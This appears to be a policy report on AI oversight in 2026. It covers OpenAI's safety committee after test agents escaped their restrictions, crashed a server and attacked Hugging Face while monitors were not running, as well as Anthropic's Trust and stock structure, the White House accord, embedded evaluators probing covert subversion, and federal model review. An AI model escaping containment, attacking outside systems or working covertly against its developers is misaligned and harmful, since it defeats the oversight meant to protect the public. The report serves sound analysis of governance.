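Someone could have told the committee on each of the first four dates. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone did, or whether its members had heard of earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

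Whether the committee knew before Hugging Face's announcement matters because the remedy depends on it. If it did not know, it could not use its powers, and OpenAI needs a rule requiring staff to report such events to it. If the members did know, they either accepted the decision to resume testing on 7 July or failed to stop it. In that case, better reporting would not have helped, and the committee would be overseeing an investigation into its own conduct.

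A committee that mainly reviews releases could easily have missed all this, because the models were unreleased and the test was internal, so there was no launch to approve. Checking the results of OpenAI's automated monitoring would not have been enough to catch it either. The company normally uses software to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it admitted that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

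It would be unfair to expect a few directors to review every alert. OpenAI later told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and most of those cases may have been minor. But restarting a dangerous test after agents had crashed a server was a single, deliberate decision, and OpenAI had time to call the committee's chair. A simple rule could have required his approval before any test resumed after agents had got round their restrictions. If the repairs were sound, this would have delayed testing by a day or two at most.

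### Part-time members and the people who inform them

All the committee's members have other jobs or commitments, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full time. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for its grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. At the trial, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The remark may mean little, because he was answering a question about staff for safety research, but it was an odd description of a body whose committee is supposed to have the final word on safety.

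A campaign group has an interest in finding faults, and a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the committee has no help. The company must lend employees to the foundation if the foundation reasonably needs them, and OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would talk regularly to its safety and security teams. But borrowed employees go back to managers whose products they have just helped to criticise.

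The delays that Kolter described suggest that a part-time committee can review a model when the company provides it with test results. Its members know enough to notice what is missing and ask for it. But the Hugging Face attack called for people who look for problems that nobody has brought to them. Four part-time directors could hardly have found the agents' message board by themselves, though a small permanent staff with access to OpenAI's internal systems might have. The agreements appear to let the foundation require such a staff.

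Until then the committee depends on employees being willing to speak up. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed sent a letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

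The three denied leaking information to the press about a type of AI model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni said they had dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs, while OpenAI was still working out its rules. Balesni said he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because she still had access to an executive's inbox, and said she reported it within minutes. The three also mentioned rumours about a memo to the board, and complained that nobody had raised the matter with them before they were dismissed.

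They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material. But even if these dismissals were fair, staff who don't know where the limits are will probably say less. Other scientists had learned a similar lesson from Oppenheimer's hearing about giving unwelcome advice. The committee has no stated power over hiring and firing, but it could ask for a confidential way for employees to reach it without going through their managers, and treat this as one of the safety practices it is supposed to oversee.

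The embedded evaluators may help more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR sent its findings directly to the committee, members could learn about training without relying on OpenAI's managers.

### California's lawsuit

California was under pressure to reconsider its agreement even before the attack. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

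On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, "without proper oversight", to test models it knew to be dangerous. The defendants are the company and the foundation, which the complaint refers to together as "OpenAI". California had accepted the foundation as a safeguard against the company a year earlier.

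IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices and that its testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement. A ruling either way would not necessarily show whether the committee neglected its duties or directors put profit before the mission.

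California wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, make the defendants give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the fines would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the orders are likely to matter more than the fines. A judge who told OpenAI how to monitor its tests would be doing part of the committee's job, and could punish OpenAI for disobeying.

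OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July or who approved the decision.

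The 2025 agreements don't require the committee to explain it either. Under the California agreement, members of a separate committee on the foundation's mission and strategy must be available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain, and the first was due around the end of October. The campaign wants the report to cover when the committee learned of the incidents and what it did about them, but under the agreement the company largely decides what to include. A trial might reveal more. Kolter described the two delays only because he was testifying in court, and California's lawyers could ask him what he knew in June.

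## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with places for five outsiders, elects directors of the company. It has no power of its own to stop a model, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model but doesn't choose who runs the company.

Seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker asks who can say no at the company when its commercial interests conflict with its mission. The answer depends on what the vote is about and, in one important case, probably on Anthropic's employees.

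### The 2023 design

When Anthropic published the trust's design in 2023, it explained that directors of an ordinary company have an incentive to put stockholders first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them and because they often receive part of their pay in shares. But if an AI model causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company and have no vote in it. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were free to weigh those people's interests, but only stockholders could remove a director who failed to do so.

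The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before taking certain actions that could significantly change the business. Trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

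The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this to the way a hospital's directors choose new directors. Management therefore cannot remove an uncooperative trustee by declining to renew her term, but her fellow trustees can.

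Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included ways to change it. Most amendments would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. As a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, because there would be less need to fix early mistakes and more at stake.

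Anthropic did not publish the voting thresholds for an amendment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry in the partly automated reference work Longterm Wiki, says that until November 2025 one route to an amendment required 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares. Another required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. If so, the founders' consent carried considerable weight even then.

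### Trustees and directors, 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, later joined OpenAI's committee. Among the other four, Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does a lot of work on national security. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, and Kanika Bahl ran global health organisations, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity.

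Of the original trustees, only Shah remained by October 2026. Anthropic had announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank and has worked in the State Department and the White House. According to Anthropic (2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson left. He had also left by the autumn. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two vacancies in October (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*), leaving four trustees and one vacancy.

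The Trust has gained a central banker, a security expert and a physicist who advises the US government on defence technology. It has lost Christiano, its only alignment researcher. Stubbs has written about the problem that AI models used in research may answer the same question differently each time, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety. At least nine people have served in about three years. New trustees need time to learn how the company works, and until then they depend more on what its managers tell them.

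The Trust's membership changed faster than its power over the board grew. The Information reported that the Trust initially filled one of five seats. Trust-appointed directors became a majority of a seven-member board in April 2026, about a year before the four-year limit.

That majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the Trust had appointed, left the board on 22 May, and his seat was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), explains that under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it then stood, the vacancy left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by the stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust still controlled most of the seats and could have ended this even split by filling the empty one, though the trustees may simply have been looking for the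 right person.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic had to describe its structure in much more detail to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
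| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

Only Classes A and N have any economic value. "General matters" include electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

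The Class F share is a single share whose votes adjust to make up 50.1% of the total. If the other shares carry 10 billion votes, it carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues new stock that brings the others to 15 billion, it carries about 15.06 billion, so the founders keep their majority when the company raises money this way. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says that each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share and that a majority normally decides. Amodei therefore does not control the 50.1% alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote.

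Four founders who agree can thus outvote all the other stockholders on a general matter. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing, so the four together might own less than 13% of it.

This control can end under a rule described in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Trust would keep its own rights. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would from then on serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor who bought the stock could not replace all the stockholders' directors at once.

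### How Anthropic fills the seven seats

The Trust elects three directors. The stockholders elect three more, though in practice Founder LLC decides that vote. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal. The founders will probably control that committee. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, is a member.

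Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust can elect most of its board. That exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that vets the Trust's fourth director.

This looks like a loss for the Trust. According to loops, the rules before the listing let the Trust elect four directors, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation did not require anyone else's consent. Anthropic still counts the seventh seat among the Trust's, and can fairly say that Class T directors make up a majority, but the trustees now need the founders' cooperation to get that majority. Having a seventh director acceptable to both sides has some merit, as when two parties to an arbitration each pick one arbitrator and agree on a third. But the founders lose little by refusing to agree, because an empty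 seat leaves the Trust with three of six directors.

### A dispute over one director

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that sometimes hides its mistakes from users. The board itself votes 4–3 to release it. The trustees think one of the four who voted for release ignored clear warnings, and they want to replace him, but the founders want him to stay.

If he holds one of the three seats that the Trust fills directly, the trustees can remove him and elect someone else. The founders' 50.1% can't stop them because this isn't a general matter. If the new director opposes the release and nobody else changes sides, a second vote goes 4–3 against it. The trustees would still have to act quickly, because replacing a director after the model is out doesn't undo the release.

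If he holds the seventh seat, the founders probably win. The trustees can ask for his removal, but the nominating committee must agree, and a committee under the founders' control could refuse. Even if he resigned, the committee could reject one replacement after another. The board would then split 3–3 on the release. If the listed company kept the old rule on ties, the chief executive would decide.

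If the stockholders elected him, the trustees have no vote at all. Any four founders can keep him in his seat.

Suppose the trustees have replaced someone who held a Trust seat, and the founders are angry enough to act against the Trust itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, so on his reading the founders' own votes are not enough. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give employees special stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

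Anthropic's staff would therefore have the final say in the worst disputes. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against directors who had barely explained themselves. Anthropic's staff might behave differently, since many presumably joined because the company emphasises safety. But many also own stock, and after the listing they can check its price every day. Trustees who replaced a director over a safety dispute would need to explain their decision to staff at once, and their reasons might include confidential test results.

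The trustees would find it even harder to remove Amodei as chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot do it directly. The board can, but the three directors whom the Trust alone elects would need a fourth vote, most likely from the director whom the founders helped to choose.

### Who decides about models

The Trust's powers concern who sits on the board. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the board would make the important decisions on the way to very powerful AI, and that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day business. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* says the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. The leaders can decline the advice.

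Anthropic's main rules for models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Trust before acting. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. The trustees could therefore learn about a risky release in time to object, but they had no vote on it.

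In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones may take the lead. The argument against it is that the promise no longer applies under close competition, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

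Little is publicly known about the Trust's part in this. The old rules called for consulting the trustees, so they presumably knew about the change in advance, but their advice is not publicly known. Their directors were not yet a majority in February and could not have blocked the change alone. For a short time after April, they could have pressed to restore the pledge. Anthropic's position was much the same in October. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. The trustees either agreed with dropping the pledge or did not think it was worth a fight.

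Dropping the pledge also made the choice of directors more important. A firm rule would have settled some alignment decisions in advance, but now the company has to decide each time how much risk to accept in order to keep up.

The board now has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The Trust appointed both. Neither is an AI specialist, but Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before selling a new product. A board that sets up its own committee can usually change or abolish it, whereas OpenAI's committee rests on signed agreements with two states. If the two members disagreed, the committee would have no majority for any recommendation.

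The rule against financial interests covers the trustees but not the directors they choose. Financial Express reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and another Trust appointee, holds 9,410 Anthropic shares as restricted stock, and that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more. It also mentions a proposed $3 million purchase involving Liddell. Anthropic argued for the Trust in 2023 partly on the grounds that paying directors in shares ties them to the stockholders. These sums may not sway men who are already rich, though, and Hastings cannot take back money in a charitable fund.

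### Insulation from investors

The best argument for the structure is that it allows unprofitable decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing's warning that decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". A fund that bought Anthropic stock and wanted faster releases could not vote the directors out. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* adds that the arrangement makes unwanted mergers harder.

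Pressure can also come from sources other than votes, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand. The company has to keep its revenue growing quickly to pay for this, and a six-month delay to an important model would hurt it however the votes were divided. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell quoted by Head Topics, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

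The insulation also protects the founders from people who might want more caution. If a group of pension funds became convinced that Anthropic was taking reckless risks and proposed restoring the pause pledge, four founders could defeat the proposal. The structure works well if the founders' judgement about safety is good and stays good, but the Trust was supposed to be a safeguard in case their judgement was poor or got worse.

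### Guardians who choose their successors

Critics disagree about whether the Trust is too secure or not secure enough. A paper described by Fortune (2026) addresses the first concern, that guardians who pick their own successors can drift from their original purpose with nobody able to replace or correct them. It calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought a long public battle with its owner, Unilever. The paper favours Anthropic's model over OpenAI's partly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust.

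The post on the Effective Altruism Forum made the opposite complaint about the same feature, arguing that a trust meant to resist investors is of little use if they can abolish it for resisting them. The post also warned, with OpenAI in mind, that formal power may not hold in practice. The Trust's governing document is still private, so outsiders cannot check how well it protects the trustees.

These two criticisms are compatible. Someone should be able to correct trustees who go badly wrong, but it should not be the people they are supposed to check. When the paper appeared, investors seemed to hold the power to override the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the new rules, founders and employees now hold it. They know far more about the company than investors do, but the Trust oversees their work. Requiring a court's approval or several months' public notice for an override would still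 allow trustees to be corrected, while doing less to weaken their independence.

Neither group of critics gives the public a role, and neither does Anthropic. The Trust's stated purpose includes the interests of people affected by AI, but those people don't elect the trustees. In Bovens's terms, the trustees have no outside forum to answer to. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take negligent trustees to court. This one is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named people, so it is hard to see how a member of the public could do the same. Anthropic could reply that trustees answerable to voters or politicians would bring political fights into the company, and Google's council shows how fast such a fight can start. But the trustees could at least publish an annual account of their advice and whether the company took it.

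### Good governance without AI expertise

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The registration statement still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, a description that fit the Trust better in 2023 than in October 2026.

A lack of alignment expertise among trustees may matter less than it seems, because they judge directors rather than models. Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which has to make unpopular decisions while politicians and investors complain, and a good alignment researcher might be very bad at that. Trustees can also hire advisers.

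In the dispute over the model that hides its mistakes, however, the trustees had to understand the warnings to decide whether a director had ignored clear ones or had reasonably judged them to be minor. If they asked Anthropic's staff to explain the warnings, they would rely on the company for the evidence against its own decision. Directors with business backgrounds would have the same problem, and the Trust would have chosen them without a specialist of its own to judge which candidates understood the subject. The trustees elect their own members and still had an empty seat after Stubbs joined, so they can fix part of this by electing a specialist without anyone's permission.

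## The White House accord of 2026 and federal review of models

OpenAI and Anthropic each devised its own form of oversight, and no federal law required other American developers to have any. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that calls for each company to have a board committee overseeing AI safety. The government had also set up a voluntary review of new models before release, under rules it does not publish.

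### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a page of text followed by a page of signatures. The title does not refer to machines that outthink people. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

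1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems. They also cover biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

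Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of directors. But financial auditors work to common standards, and a company that publishes false accounts breaks the law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. It also has no penalties and originally had no deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. The signatories expected the four layers to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", in the words quoted by IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But they did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, which go to each company's own directors.

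The auditor's task is also narrow. If a company's rules exempt its internal cyber security tests from automated monitoring, an auditor who checks that the monitors run wherever the rules require them would find nothing wrong. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The board committee's task is to oversee the controls and get problems fixed. The accord does not give it the power to delay a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already had. A company could give its committee that power, but the accord does not require it.

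The companies largely wrote the text themselves. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which draws on Gold's report, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles the main companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

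### Two months later

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on board review, under which each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord.

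Two signatories have a committee that might qualify. OpenAI's dates from 2024, but it belongs to the non-profit foundation, not the company's board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members. The CNA report names no committee at Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Nvidia and SpaceX mostly sell products other than AI models, so they may have few directors who know much about alignment.

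Soon after signing, Google took a different kind of precaution by giving its next model, Gemini 4 Argon, to trusted cyber security partners first. OpenAI went furthest on the third layer, with agreements that it said supported its commitments under the accord.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside testers have examined OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers usually had little time with the company's staff and records. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

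On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit independent embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges went well beyond the accord, which does not specify how much an auditor may see. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, which cover a first phase.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
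|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access to pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A single run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
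| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Apollo will test four claims that a committee making an alignment decision would want checked: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

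Talking to staff is harder. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under that rule, an engineer who suspects her manager is hiding a failed test would probably stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees properly.

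Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo can explain to readers how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions. This puts some pressure on OpenAI but does not supply the missing evidence.

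Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this an embedded evaluator's main job, and it is close to what the accord asks of an outside auditor. A broader METR study of OpenAI's monitoring might cover part of it, but METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to look at how test results affect decisions to release models.

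The assessors' independence varies too. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work for OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. A company also has a fair reason to protect its training methods from leaks. But Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise.

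### Audits that the law requires

Illinois's law SB 315 makes audits compulsory. The auditors assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Unlike the accord's auditors, they have a legal basis for their work, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass an audit.

California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This should make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor who is sympathetic to it, though a list of qualified auditors does not by itself oblige anyone to use one.

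In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft federal bill that would go further. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license audit organisations, and frontier developers would have to hire one of them. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough to prevent a catastrophe and recommend changes. Trahan's staff told Transformer that the final bill would force companies to carry out those recommendations.

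In exchange, the draft barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Several safety groups opposed it for this reason, while others thought a working federal system justified the restriction. Trahan later co-sponsored another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian-led federal body in charge of overseeing frontier models.

### Thirty days with the government

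The federal review of models began with an executive order that Trump signed in June, a week after withdrawing an earlier version at the last minute. It set up voluntary testing of frontier models and gave the government early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that description, and the tests used for that decision may be classified.

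On 4 August the major developers agreed at the White House to a framework for carrying out the order. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from people familiar with it and from press reports. It covers closed models (those that developers do not release for download) if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It reportedly defines neither condition clearly. A developer can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies examine it in a secure environment.

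The review cannot legally stop a release. A company can decline to take part, or release the model at the end of the 30 days whatever the officials think. OpenAI seems to want to keep this limit. In policy proposals from the same week as the order, it called for compulsory government testing of the most capable models, but without any power to "approve or block deployments". The reviewers answer to the president, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company submitted a model, what the officials found or whether the company changed anything in response.

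The review would also come too late to cover a company's early internal use of a model, which is an important stage. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, by which time a company may have been using them for weeks. The policy analyst Dave Kasten called the 30-day limit a reasonable compromise, but pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it. The framework would reportedly restrict employees' access to a model, an unusually strict rule on internal use, but only during the review itself.

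The secrecy annoyed people who otherwise disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models with the government's approval. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that US officials worry about most.

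### Two federal panels

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a panel of officials meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members.

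The panel has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so its report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its reported charter covers risks to banks, power, water, farming and emergency services, as well as the possible costs of excessive regulation. The panel is also to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards, which could matter a lot for oversight. Under such a duty, federal officials might have heard about OpenAI's agents well before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

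The Force cannot impose such a duty itself because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). However, some of its members have powers through their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit would be taking a legal risk.

The Defense Department's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee has a firmer basis, because U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, required the department to create it by April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other named seats go to senior officers and defence officials, including the holder of Michael's post. No seat is reserved for an independent scientist like those who advised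 against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

The Steering Committee has to prepare the department for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach general intelligence. It must forecast the technology, study what adversaries might do with it, and propose ways for people to override it. The law does not give the committee power to halt a project, either inside the department or at a company. The committee must meet quarterly and report to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. The Force does not have to report to Congress. The law that created the Steering Committee expires at the end of 2027.

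### Capture by companies and by officials

Companies can capture oversight by writing the standards themselves. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to do this, and they have an interest in standards that all six can meet without slowing down. Stricter standards also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring mention antitrust suits by plaintiffs who accuse AI companies of conspiring to "pace" development, and a joint rule that delayed the companies' products might strengthen that case. A government that set the rule by law would largely remove the problem.

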